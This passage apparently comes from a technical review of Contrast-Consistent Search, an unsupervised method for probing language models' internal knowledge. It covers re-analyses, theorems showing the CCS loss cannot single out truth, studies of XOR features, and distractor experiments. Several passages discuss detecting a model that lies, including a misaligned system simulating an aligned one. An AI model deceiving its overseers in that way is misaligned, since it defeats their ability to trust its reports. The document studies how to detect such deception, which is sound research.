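But many other directions worked almost as well as the first one CCS found. The researcher used a procedure known as recursive CCS, which trains a series of probes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, so that no probe can reuse an earlier direction. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, especially on UnifiedQA, where the first probe scored 92 per cent and the second 91.

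One interpretation is that the activations contain many truth-like features, and that CCS picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. The co-author who replied to the re-analysis suggested a simpler explanation, that true and false texts form two well-separated clusters which many different boundaries can divide. In two dimensions, for example, if the true texts are at (1, 1) and the false ones at (−1, −1), the horizontal and vertical axes each separate them perfectly, although the axes are at right angles. Both axes give the same answer to every question, so for practical purposes there is only one feature.

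In this picture, the diagonal from one clump to the other contains all the information, and removing it puts both clumps at the same point. The researcher tried the equivalent on real activations by removing the direction from the mean of the false texts to the mean of the true ones. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50 per cent. Removing the direction CCS had found barely reduced the next probe's accuracy, so CCS had missed the most important direction.

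This result may reflect linear algebra more than anything about language models, which would make it weaker evidence for a single feature. Removing the difference between two class means makes the means equal in any dataset, and linear classifiers then usually perform poorly. A reader of the re-analysis showed this with artificial data in which two independent dimensions each predicted the label. Removing the one direction made a linear classifier fail there too. Distinguishing the two explanations would require checking whether the 20 probes make mistakes on the same questions.

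The re-analysis also cast doubt on how truth-like the probes' outputs are. On test questions, the trained probes sometimes had a higher CCS loss than a probe that gives 0.4 to every text, which has a loss of 0.2. They often rated both texts of a pair as true, or both as false. The confident, well-separated predictions in the original paper's illustration came from the training questions. The co-author did not consider this a serious problem, because a method without labels can train on the questions it has to answer, and he cared more about accuracy than the loss.

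### Trouble with left-to-right models

CCS had performed relatively poorly on GPT-J from the start. The original prompts end with the answer, so the probe uses the activations right where the answer appears. The March 2023 re-analysis tested whether CCS still works when more text follows the answer.

Adding a full stop at the end made no difference, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" sharply reduced the accuracy of CCS on GPT-J's last layer in some cases. A supervised probe on the same activations kept its accuracy. These two endings reduced the accuracy of CCS less eight layers earlier, and on UnifiedQA's encoder they had no effect at either depth.

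A plausible explanation is that the last layer of a model like GPT-J mostly holds the information used to predict the next word. Right after an answer, this may include whether the answer was correct. After "That's right!", that information is less useful for prediction, so the last layer may retain less of it than the middle layers did. This is speculative, and it doesn't explain why the supervised probe could still find the information. The practical lesson for CCS was to use middle layers.

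In a 2023 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Bashkansky and colleagues replicated a method by Belrose and Mallen for improving CCS on autoregressive models. They also studied the effect of putting several worked examples in the prompt, and added an early-exit baseline, which applies the model's own output step to the activations of an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This makes the comparison fairer, because if CCS on a middle layer beats the model's final answer, the advantage may come from the layer rather than from CCS. A baseline from the same layer can reveal this.

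### The contrast pairs and the loss

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that the contrast pairs accounted for most of CCS's performance, rather than the consistency loss, which many readers had credited, because PCA and bimodal salience search on the differences between paired activations reached 97 and 98 per cent of CCS's accuracy. These percentages are ratios of average scores, 69.2 and 69.8 divided by 71.2. Another version of the paper gives 70.1 and 70.2, which puts both ratios between 98 and 99 per cent.

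Such ratios overstate how well the alternatives perform, because random guessing, with 50 per cent accuracy, would reach 70 per cent of CCS's accuracy. The two clustering methods achieve about 95 per cent of CCS's improvement over chance, which is still close enough to support the argument.

PCA may do so well because it rewards something similar to the CCS loss. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the positions of a pair's two normalised texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average zero, so the spread that PCA maximises is

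$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The squares are large when the texts lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. A pair at 1 and −1 contributes 4, while a pair at 1 and 1 contributes nothing. Emmons credited this decomposition to Nora Belrose. On this view, PCA on contrast pairs already favors roughly the same properties that CCS states explicitly, and most of this effect comes from subtracting one text's activations from the other's in each pair.

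### Plain sentences and their negations

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (July 2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on simple statements, such as "The earth orbits the sun", paired with their negations. These pairs were closer to the standard example used to explain CCS than the original datasets were. They took the statements from collections of scientific facts and facts about companies, and used LLaMA 30b, an autoregressive model from Meta with 33 billion parameters.

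The probes reached a very low loss but were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the training run. The table shows the results for three of the model's 60 layers.

| Layer | CCS loss | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negated sentences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8 |
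| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2 |

About half the sentences of each kind were true, so a probe that tracked truth should have averaged about 0.5 on both. In two of the layers, the probes had instead learned to recognise negation, even though Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the activations. In the third layer, the probes satisfied the loss in some other way that did not improve accuracy. The worry that normalisation might leave traces of the label was therefore justified, at least for this model and material.

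These figures, however, come from a small neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units, whereas the original CCS probe is linear. Once normalisation has given both groups a mean of zero, a linear probe's input to the sigmoid averages $b$ for plain and negated sentences alike, so the probe cannot place all the plain sentences above the threshold and all the negated ones below it. A network with a hidden layer can do this because it can also use differences in the shape of the two groups' distributions. Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings and report similar outcomes, but we can't tell from the detailed numbers how badly a linear probe would have done.

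It is also unclear how much of the failure is specific to CCS. In a separate experiment on the same model, probes trained with labels, using a method by Azaria and Mitchell, scored between 81 and 83 per cent on scientific facts but only 37 to 41 per cent on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to between 53 and 60 per cent. LLaMA's activations may therefore lack the clean truth direction that CCS assumes, or the probes may have needed more varied examples to find one.

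Levinstein and Herrmann did not expect better normalisation to solve the problem, because they thought that coherence alone cannot single out truth. Take the property "true and commonly believed". For any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1.$$

If the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed is 0.7, the probability that it is false or not commonly believed must be 0.3. These add up to one, just as the probabilities of truth and falsehood do. Checking the other axioms of probability would rule out some alternatives to truth, but far from all of them.

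This identity doesn't carry over directly to CCS, because a probe applies the same rule to both texts of a pair. For an unpopular truth, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so both outputs would be low and the consistency loss would penalise them. To follow the identity, the probe would have to recognise which text is negated and treat it differently, which seems possible given the LLaMA probes. The other example, "believed by most people", doesn't require this as long as most people have a view on the matter.

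### Which direction the loss favours

*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows et al., November 2023) compares CCS with several other ways of choosing a direction from the same contrast pairs. It uses five datasets and three models: UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and the autoregressive GPT-Neo. Its random baseline is the average accuracy of ten untrained directions.

| Activations | CCS | PCA | Random directions | Supervised probe |
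|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 68.6 | 73.8 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 83.1 | 75.3 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| DeBERTa | 77.4 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 91.4 |
| GPT-Neo | 55.1 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 75.8 |
| Average | 71.1 | 73.1 | 63.9 | 86.7 |

CCS covers 57 per cent of the distance between 50 per cent accuracy and the supervised probe, but only 31 per cent of the distance between the random directions and the supervised probe. On GPT-Neo it scores slightly below the random directions on average, so training brought no improvement there.

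PCA's small overall lead combines large differences in both directions. CCS scored 50 per cent to PCA's 82.5 on DeBERTa's activations for AG News, but 94 to PCA's 76.8 on UnifiedQA's decoder for Amazon reviews. With only five datasets, a few such cases determine which method scores higher overall.

To find out what CCS looks for, Fry and colleagues designed a simpler loss with an adjustable balance between two aims:

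$$L_{\text{MD}} = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2.$$

Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the mean squared distance between a pair's two texts along the chosen direction. $\sigma_m^2$ is the mean square of the sum of their positions, which is small when they lie at similar distances on opposite sides of zero. When $\lambda = 0$, the loss depends only on the distance and is equivalent to PCA, and when $\lambda$ is near 1, it depends mostly on how closely each pair is centred on zero.

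The new loss imitated CCS best when $\lambda$ was at least 0.9, on every model and dataset. Fry and colleagues measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Directions from the new loss had an average similarity of 0.63 to those from CCS, compared with 0.78 between separate runs of CCS and 0.17 between PCA and CCS. The consistency requirement therefore influences which direction CCS picks, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate on average. A different choice of $\lambda$ raised accuracy to 75.6 per cent, but finding it required labels, so this does not count as an unsupervised improvement. Fry and colleagues concluded that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs, not the particular loss.

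A low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two probes make different predictions, as the example of the two axes showed. Fry and colleagues left comparing the predictions for future work. Farquhar and colleagues included such a comparison for CCS and PCA in their critique the following month.

The same paper argues against treating the outputs of CCS as probabilities. After averaging, the probe answers "Yes" whenever $p(x^+)$ is greater than $p(x^-)$. The sigmoid never reverses the order of its inputs, so this is the same as

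$$\theta^\top\left(\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\right) > 0.$$

The probe's answer depends only on the difference between the two texts' positions along the direction. For example, the true and false texts of one question might lie at 5 and 3, and those of another question at −3 and −5. No threshold separates true from false, because the false text at 3 lies above the true text at −3. But the true text is higher in each pair, so the probe gets both questions right. If "Yes" is the right answer to both, the averaged probability with a weight of 1 is only about 0.52 for each question.

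The constant $b$ has dropped out of the formula, so it can influence CCS's classifications only through its effect on training. This rules out one suggested explanation for CCS's small lead over PCA in the original experiments, that CCS can adjust such a constant when it classifies and PCA can't.

The formula also explains how outputs near 0.5 can be accurate. On BoolQ, Fry and colleagues found that outputs clustered around 0.5 with UnifiedQA's decoder, where CCS got 97.8 per cent right. With the encoder, the outputs were much more confident, but accuracy was 52.3 per cent, about chance under this scoring rule. Levinstein and Herrmann had already objected that the confidence loss rewards extreme values whatever the model's own degree of belief. Changing the outputs for a pair from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts that loss from 0.16 to 0.0001.

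Together these results explain much of CCS's accuracy. Each contrast pair cancels most of what its two texts share, and on the easier datasets the right answer accounts for so much of the remaining difference that PCA, and to some extent even random directions, can find it. But most of the re-analyses used the same kind of questions as the original experiments, so better baselines could not show whether a probe tracks the model's own knowledge or human opinion.

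## Theoretical arguments on whether consistency can single out truth

Accuracy scores could not show which feature a successful probe tracks, so researchers also made theoretical arguments. Collin Burns gave reasons to expect that searching for logically consistent features would find a model's own beliefs. Google DeepMind's researchers responded with two proofs that the CCS loss cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Researchers then debated which properties a language model stores in a form that a linear probe can use.

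### Burns's case for a short list of candidates

Burns set out his argument in his companion post to the CCS paper, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. The argument concerns a future model, GPT-n, which still learns by predicting text but knows things no human knows. He assumed that this model does not actively disguise its internal representations.

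Even so, GPT-n might not represent whether a given sentence is true. Its knowledge could be unconnected to language, like that of the game-playing program MuZero. Burns thought this unlikely. Suppose a prompt lists very hard questions with correct answers that only the model can check. A good predictor of text should continue the pattern with more correct answers. Representing whether each answer is true helps it recognise this pattern, just as representing the mood of a text helps it predict what comes next.

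Truth would not be the only consistent feature, however. A model trained on human text will also represent something like "what a human would say", and this feature is roughly consistent under negation too, since people who accept a statement usually reject its opposite. Burns thought CCS in its existing form might well find this feature instead of truth. He proposed finding all the candidate features and then choosing between them.

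This works only if the list is short. Burns thought it would be, because representing most points of view is rarely useful to a model. For a random question, it may help to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would call it true, but representing whether Bill Gates would call it true would seldom help unless the prompt asks about him. A modified CCS could then collect the candidates by repeatedly looking for a low-loss feature uncorrelated with those already found.

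If truth is on the list of candidates, picking it out takes little information. One bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, halves the list, so $k$ bits are enough for $2^k$ candidates. Burns imagined that two to eight candidates would remain, which would take one to three bits. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably make little difference.

He also sketched how to supply these bits without labels. One idea, which he credited to Beth Barnes, is to use questions too hard for any human. On such questions, "what a human would say" should be near 50 per cent, while the model's own belief should be confident.

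A harder case is a model that also has a feature representing what a misaligned AI system (one with aims its developers did not intend) would say. This feature and the model's belief would disagree exactly where the imagined system lies. Burns supposed that lying has to be deliberate and should therefore leave traces. If so, the lies should be easier to predict from the representations belonging to the imagined system than from those belonging to the honest answers, and this difference would show which feature is the model's belief.

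A reader of the post questioned the test that uses hard questions, because people are often confident when they are wrong, especially if they believe they have all the relevant information. In the diamond vault example, a person who sees perfect footage from a hacked camera says that the diamond is safe rather than "I don't know". The test would identify the human feature only on questions where people realise how little they know.

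### Theorem 1: any yes-or-no property fits the loss

Farquhar and colleagues challenged the premise that few features satisfy the consistency requirement. Let $h$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question $q_i$. It may have nothing to do with the right answer. Their first theorem concerns the probe

$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

The theorem states that this probe has a CCS loss of zero, the lowest possible value, and that its averaged prediction is $h(q_i)$.

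The proof consists of putting these outputs into the formulas. Subtracting $p(x_i^-)$ from 1 gives back $h(q_i)$, so

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h(q_i) - h(q_i)\right]^2 = 0,$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h(q_i),\, 1 - h(q_i)\}^2 = 0,$$

$$\tilde p(q_i) = \frac{h(q_i) + h(q_i)}{2} = h(q_i).$$

The second line holds because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers in the brackets is always 0.

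For example, suppose an experimenter completes each of four film reviews once with the answer "positive" and once with "negative", then adds the same meaningless last word, either "banana" or "shed", to both texts of a pair. Let $h$ be 1 for "banana" and 0 for "shed".

| Review | Last word | Output for "positive" text | Output for "negative" text | Loss | Averaged prediction | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
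| Favourable | banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Favourable | shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is zero in every row, but the predictions follow the last word and are right for only two of the four reviews. A probe that got all four right would also have zero loss. There are $2^4 = 16$ ways to assign 0 or 1 to four questions, and $2^{1000}$ ways for 1,000 questions. By the theorem, each assignment has a probe with zero loss.

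### Theorem 2: the same loss with different answers

An actual CCS probe ends in a sigmoid, whose output never reaches 0 or 1, so its loss never reaches zero. The second theorem covers such probes. It shows that for any probe and any desired set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss, provided that no averaged prediction is exactly 0.5. The new probe keeps the original's two outputs for each question where the original already gives the desired answer, and replaces each output $p$ with $1 - p$ for the other questions.

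This requires the corrected confidence loss that Farquhar and colleagues use:

$$L_{\text{confidence}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\left\{p(x^+),\; p(x^-),\; 1 - p(x^+),\; 1 - p(x^-)\right\}^2.$$

It is small when either output is close to 0 or 1. Subtracting each output from 1 reorders the four numbers but doesn't change the smallest. In the consistency loss, the same replacement only reverses the sign of the number being squared, so the loss stays the same.

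The corrected total for the earlier pair of outputs, 0.9 and 0.2, is 0.02. Unlike the original loss, it stays the same when the outputs become 0.1 and 0.8, even though the answer changes from "Yes" to "No".

The CCS loss does not determine whether a probe's high outputs mean true or false. Theorem 2 extends this ambiguity to each question separately, so $N$ questions have $2^N$ equally good sets of answers instead of two. A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe tracks truth, because for every set of wrong answers there is some probe with the same loss.

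Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to 2019 work on disentangled representations, which are meant to separate the independent factors behind a set of data, such as an object's shape and colour. That work also indicated that identifying the right representation requires some supervision. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued on more philosophical grounds that coherence alone does not pick out truth.

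### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that these probes exist but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, not that they can be linear or that training would find them.

Theorem 1 is substantially limited because it allows the probe to be any function from texts to numbers. With that much freedom, even supervised learning looks hopeless, since correct labels for 100 questions are compatible with any answer to the 101st. Supervised learning works in practice because the functions it uses are restricted and tend to rely on features that carry over to new cases. Burns's argument was likewise about the few features inside a model that might satisfy the loss, not all possible functions. The theorems refute the idea that the loss by itself singles out truth, but they don't show that a model contains many such features.

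Restricting the method to linear probes does not settle the matter in his favour either. If the activation vectors have more entries than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually fit almost any set of answers to the training questions, but it would only have memorised those answers and would fail on new questions. A property is a serious rival to truth only if a direction in the activations also indicates that property for new texts, and whether there are many such directions depends on the model.

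When several directions fit the loss equally well, which one training finds depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training setup to favour some solutions over others. These biases can vary with the prompt, the optimisation procedure and the model, and Farquhar and colleagues knew of no robust argument that they favour knowledge. The most prominent feature might be knowledge, but it might also be the answer word, which normalisation only partly removes, or something else. Farquhar and colleagues also thought the burden of proof lay with the method's defenders, since nobody had given theoretical reasons to expect linear probes to find knowledge and few other things.

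### The exclusive-or of "banana" and the answer

The DeepMind researchers found that many trained CCS probes did distinguish "banana" from "shed". Sam Marks, who had studied how models represent true and false statements, thought this should be impossible. Both texts of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detects "banana" gives them the same output, either 1 or 0. The corrected loss for such a pair is 1, compared with 0.2 for a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything, so training should have moved away from this solution.

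Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, replied that the probe instead learns the exclusive-or (XOR) of "banana" and the answer word. The XOR of two properties is 1 when exactly one of them holds and 0 otherwise.

| Last word | Answer word | Ends in "banana"? | Answer is "negative"? | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | positive | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| banana | negative | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| shed | positive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
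| shed | negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the probe from Theorem 1. For a review with "banana", it gives 1 for the "positive" text and 0 for the "negative" text, and for a review with "shed" it gives the reverse. The two outputs always add to one. The averaged prediction for the pair reveals the last word, though the output for a single text does not.

Normalisation is meant to remove the effect of the answer word, but it does not prevent this. It removes the answer word as a separate feature, because the fourth column is 0 for every "positive" text and 1 for every "negative" text, and subtracting each group's mean makes every value 0. It does not remove the exclusive-or. If half the reviews end in "banana", the exclusive-or has a mean of 0.5 in both groups, and subtracting 0.5 turns 1 and 0 into 0.5 and −0.5. The difference between the two texts of a pair is then 1 for every "banana"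 review and −1 for every "shed" review. PCA on these differences can therefore find the same two groups, even though the plain "banana" feature cancels out when one text is subtracted from the other.

Stronger normalisation would not help, because truth is also an exclusive-or. A text about a film review is true if the review is favourable and the answer is "positive", or if the review is unfavourable and the answer is "negative". This is the exclusive-or of "the review is favourable" and "the answer is 'negative'". Replacing "ends in 'banana'" with "favourable" in the table above gives the truth values. Shah pointed out that a procedure that removed such combinations would also remove the one CCS is supposed to find.

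### Tests of whether models represent exclusive-ors

The explanation works only if the language model does something unusual and encodes the exclusive-or of two properties along a further direction in its activations. Without that direction, a linear probe cannot recover the exclusive-or reliably. On a plot with one yes-or-no property on each axis, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The exclusive-or puts diagonally opposite corners in the same class, so no straight line separates the two classes. A line can get at most three corners right, or 75 per cent if the four combinations are equally common.

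Shah suggested that a model might have such a direction because it could be useful to later layers. There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two properties $a$ and $b$. With one direction for each property, a linear probe can compute all of them except the exclusive-or and its negation. With a third direction for the exclusive-or, it can compute all 16. He said the team's unpublished visualisations supported this for their distractor experiments. He guessed that the pattern was common but did not claim it held for every pair of features.

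Marks found Shah's claim so implausible that he tried to refute it, but on 3 January 2024 he conceded in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* that Shah was right.

Marks used LLaMA-2-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, and statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", along with negated ones. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. There is no obvious reason for a model to compute the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains 'not'". Yet linear probes on the activations at the final full stop recovered it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. Marks got similar results when the names came at the end, and when random text ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

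In a variant that closely resembles the normalisation in CCS, Marks subtracted the means of the plain and negated statements separately. A linear probe could then no longer detect the word "not", but it could still recover the exclusive-or of "not" and "Alice".

He also shuffled the model's parameters, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps many of the parameters' statistical properties. The names and the word "not" remained detectable, but detection of the exclusive-or fell to a level that a simple "either or both" rule can reach. The direction therefore seems to depend on training, although a reader's simulation suggests that chance may play some part. The reader passed artificial data through ten random layers and found exclusive-ors only when the input repeated the same information many times, as language models' activations often do.

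The discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* also contains weaker results. One researcher prepended the same names to Amazon reviews and probed a different model. The probes scored over 90 per cent on the name and on the sentiment, but no more than 75 per cent on their exclusive-or, which is no better than the "either or both" rule. The researcher had low confidence in this result. Others examined Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, and found that accuracy exceeded 75 per cent only in the last layer at one point in training.

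The data in the original test also had a weakness. Marks trained his probes on 80 per cent of 3,000 statements, fewer than the 5,120 entries in each activation vector. Some probes scored below 50 per cent, probably because the training and test statements were not independent. For instance, if statements mentioning India are true more often than average in the training set, they must be true less often in the test set. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs, mainly to check for this problem, and noted that a more thorough test would need features that do not depend on single words.

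Even where models represent exclusive-ors, these appear to be weaker than ordinary features. In Marks's data, the word "not" lay along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth. This weakness would also explain why probes generalise as well as they do. A truth probe trained only on statements that begin with "Alice:" may rely on both truth and the exclusive-or of truth and "Bob", because the two are the same on those statements. On statements that begin with "Bob:", the exclusive-or reverses, and if it were as strong as the truth feature, the two would cancel and the probe would do no better than chance. Marks found that such a probe also worked well on the "Bob" statements.

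This weakness offers CCS only limited protection, because normalisation and the comparison within pairs remove most of the influence of plain features, which would otherwise dominate. The remaining candidates are mainly exclusive-ors, including truth and those involving "banana", and CCS is likely to find the strongest. Shah thought a model might develop truth as an important feature in its own right because it is useful, even though it is technically an exclusive-or. This is a reason to expect CCS to find truth often, but it does not guarantee that it will.

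Marks suggested that exclusive-ors could also explain some of the original CCS results. If even small models represent exclusive-ors of simple word features, a probe could do well on film reviews by using the exclusive-or of "the review contains 'great'" and "the answer is 'positive'". CCS could then succeed without any general representation of truth, even on prompts that he doubted such small models could understand.

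### How many truth-like features there are

Burns's plan depends on there being few consistent directions, but Fabien Roger, who carried out the March 2023 re-analysis, argued that there could be astronomically many. Suppose a model stores each fact along its own axis, with the fact at 1 and its negation at −1. With two facts, the first and its negation lie at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the second and its negation at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The direction $(1, 1)$ classifies both facts as true. The direction $(1, -1)$ classifies the first as true and the second as false, but it is just as consistent, because each negation still gets the opposite value. The directions $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are consistent for the same reason. With $d$ facts, there are $2^d$ such directions. In this arrangement, a linear probe can express every arbitrary property in Theorem 1.

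Roger did not think that real models store facts this way. He thought they were more likely to sort facts into groups, such as claims that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, or claims that go with accepting climate change. Later in training, a model might represent truth by choosing the right combination of these existing groups. Ten independent groups would already give 1,024 combinations, the largest number that Burns had considered. A hundred would give about $10^{30}$, and picking one out would take 100 bits. Directions that are only approximately consistent would add many more.

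Roger saw a possible way around the problem that does not require finding the truth feature. To check whether an input is bad, one could search for any consistent feature that separates it from obviously good inputs. If the model represents the input as bad, its truth feature will separate them, so the check should not miss it. But the check will also raise a false alarm whenever another consistent feature, such as the opinion of a simulated human, separates a good input from the others. With $10^{30}$ consistent features to choose from, almost any input would raise the alarm, so the proposal still needs a way to exclude obscure features without excluding truth. Roger hoped that simplicity or prominence could do this.

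Farquhar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering what helps predict text. The internet contains writing by political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions, and a model can predict this writing better if it represents what each of them believes. Models also seem able to store more features than their activation vectors have entries, by using directions that overlap slightly, so a lack of space need not limit them to a few such features.

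The DeepMind researchers also considered more capable systems, which might simulate non-human agents. A misaligned system could have a good model of what an aligned one would say. It might also represent an agent almost identical to itself but wrong about one claim, because it is useful to reason about what would follow if one were wrong. Burns's test with superhuman questions would not exclude these agents, since they could be as knowledgeable and confident as the model itself.

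This argument is also speculative. The researchers admitted that they had no solid empirical evidence against a short list. They had used claims associated with particular political views to look for cases where CCS recovers other people's beliefs, but mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them still put the probability of their hypothesis at about 90 to 95 per cent, and one put it at 75 per cent.

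Some readers doubted that there was anything to find, since they thought a model trained only to predict human text simulates people and has no beliefs of its own. Another reader replied with a story in which children expect to find cookies in the kitchen, but their father has already eaten them. To predict what happens when the children go in, a model has to represent the cookies' absence separately from what the children believe. It may also be simpler for a model to track one reality and treat beliefs and fictions as departures from it than to store every point of view separately. These arguments support Burns's assumption that truth is among the features a model represents, though in a story the reality being tracked is only what is true within the story.

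The number of candidates matters less if truth is easier to read from the activations than the other candidates are. A commenter on Burns's post argued that if a linear probe can find the truth, then reporting it is much simpler than computing an answer that merely looks true. Stricter consistency checks could rule out any remaining simpler candidates that are not truth. On this view, success depends mainly on how simply a model represents truth. The same is true of supervised methods, because they also need the honest solution to be simpler than the alternatives.

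Farquhar and colleagues agree that further consistency requirements could exclude trivial distractors such as "banana", but they expect the beliefs of simulated agents to remain, because these satisfy many of the same logical requirements as knowledge. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic also expected most purely unsupervised methods for eliciting truthful answers to run into difficulties. Stricter checks could even exclude the model's own beliefs and keep a more consistent feature instead, because assigning fully coherent probabilities to many connected claims takes an enormous amount of computation. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very powerful system would manage it.

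The commenter who defended simplicity was less sure about models that know more than people do. A model trained on human text would understandably have a simple feature for claims that people regard as true, but it is less clear why it would have one for claims that no human can evaluate. He thought truth was more likely than not to remain the simpler thing to report, at least for some time after models pass human level. He was particularly interested in whether methods like CCS would work on systems such as Go programs, which have never learned from true sentences written by people.

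## Experiments that planted a competing feature in the text

The two theorems prove that a probe can have the lowest possible loss without tracking truth, but not that training finds such probes in real models. To test this, the DeepMind researchers added a feature to the text that was unrelated to the right answer, then checked whether the trained probes followed that feature or the right answer. They had hoped to use CCS themselves. In a companion post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say they spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector that would compare what a model represents as true with what it claims.

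### Two versions of each prompt

The experiments used three models. Chinchilla-70B is an autoregressive model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters, which the researchers mostly probed at layer 30 of 80. T5-11B also appeared in the original CCS experiments. T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. The main datasets were IMDb, BoolQ and DBpedia. Farquhar and colleagues left out the original study's other datasets for legal reasons or because CCS had done poorly on them. They used one prompt template per dataset after finding that a larger set made little difference.

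Each experiment compares a default prompt with a modified one. The researchers trained CCS, PCA and k-means for each prompt. K-means is a standard method that divides points into a chosen number of groups, here two, so that each point lies close to its group's mean. Like PCA, it used the differences between paired activations. Probes with random weights provided a lower baseline, and logistic regression with the correct labels provided an upper baseline. The upper baseline was measured on the training examples, so it may be somewhat too high.

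The researchers ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. For CCS, the seeds change only the probe's starting weights, so the spread of the results shows how much they depend on those weights. The researchers scored most probes twice, against the right answers and against the planted feature.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

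In the first experiment, Chinchilla processed film reviews followed by the answer "positive" or "negative". The modified prompts added a word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a pair ended with the same word.

All three unsupervised methods classified the reviews accurately with the default prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50 per cent, with the modified prompts. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy. The CCS results fell into two groups, and many seeds identified the added word perfectly.

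The activations still contained information about sentiment. A plot of their first three principal components shows a clear division by added word and a fainter one by sentiment, and logistic regression still predicted sentiment well. The unsupervised methods had found the added word instead of sentiment.

The modified prompts also changed which token's activations the probe uses. It always uses the last token, which is the answer in the default prompt but the added word in the modified one. Text after the answer had already made CCS perform worse on GPT-J, so this change could account for part of the drop. The experiment did not include a control that added the same word to every review, which would have tested this.

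*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* replicated the experiment on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. With pairs of random words after the reviews, CCS classified sentiment with 53 per cent accuracy, compared with 51 for PCA and 94 for logistic regression. Normalising the activations separately within clusters of similar texts, which removes much of the added word's influence, raised CCS to 77 per cent and PCA to 81. The probes still used the last token, so its position cannot explain most of the failure.

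The results for other models and datasets were less uniform. Chinchilla showed roughly the same pattern on BoolQ, although CCS was not very accurate there even with the default prompt. T5-11B showed a similar pattern on film reviews and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant. The unsupervised methods could often still recover the right answers from it, though CCS found the added word with some seeds.

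With Chinchilla on DBpedia, PCA and k-means still mostly found the right topic, because the first principal component corresponded to the right topic and the second to the added word. CCS sometimes found the right topic and sometimes the added word.

These DBpedia results complicate the claim that unsupervised methods find the most prominent feature. If prominence means spread along a direction, the claim is true of PCA by definition, but CCS sometimes found the feature with the smaller spread. Farquhar and colleagues use "prominent" more broadly, to mean whatever the inductive biases of the training setup favour, but in that sense one can't tell which feature is prominent before training the probe. It is safer to say that CCS finds one of several strong features, and that the starting weights can determine which.

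### Alice states an opinion

Real datasets rarely contain anything as odd as a stray "Banana", so the second experiment used a more natural distractor. The modified prompt introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gives the review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. It ends with a request for another opinion and the answer "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

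With Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. This time the CCS seeds did not split into two groups. The researchers found the same problem at every layer of the model that they tested, and often on the other datasets and models.

One mention of Alice's view was enough to make the probes predict it in Chinchilla and T5-11B. For T5-FLAN-XXL, which is instruction-tuned, the researchers had to repeat her view in different words, adding, for example, that Alice is sure the reader agrees. With five mentions, the probes usually predicted her view, although CCS results still varied across seeds. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust.

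The text contains two opinion words, Alice's and the final one, and a probe could get this result by detecting whether they match. The result therefore doesn't establish that the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes.

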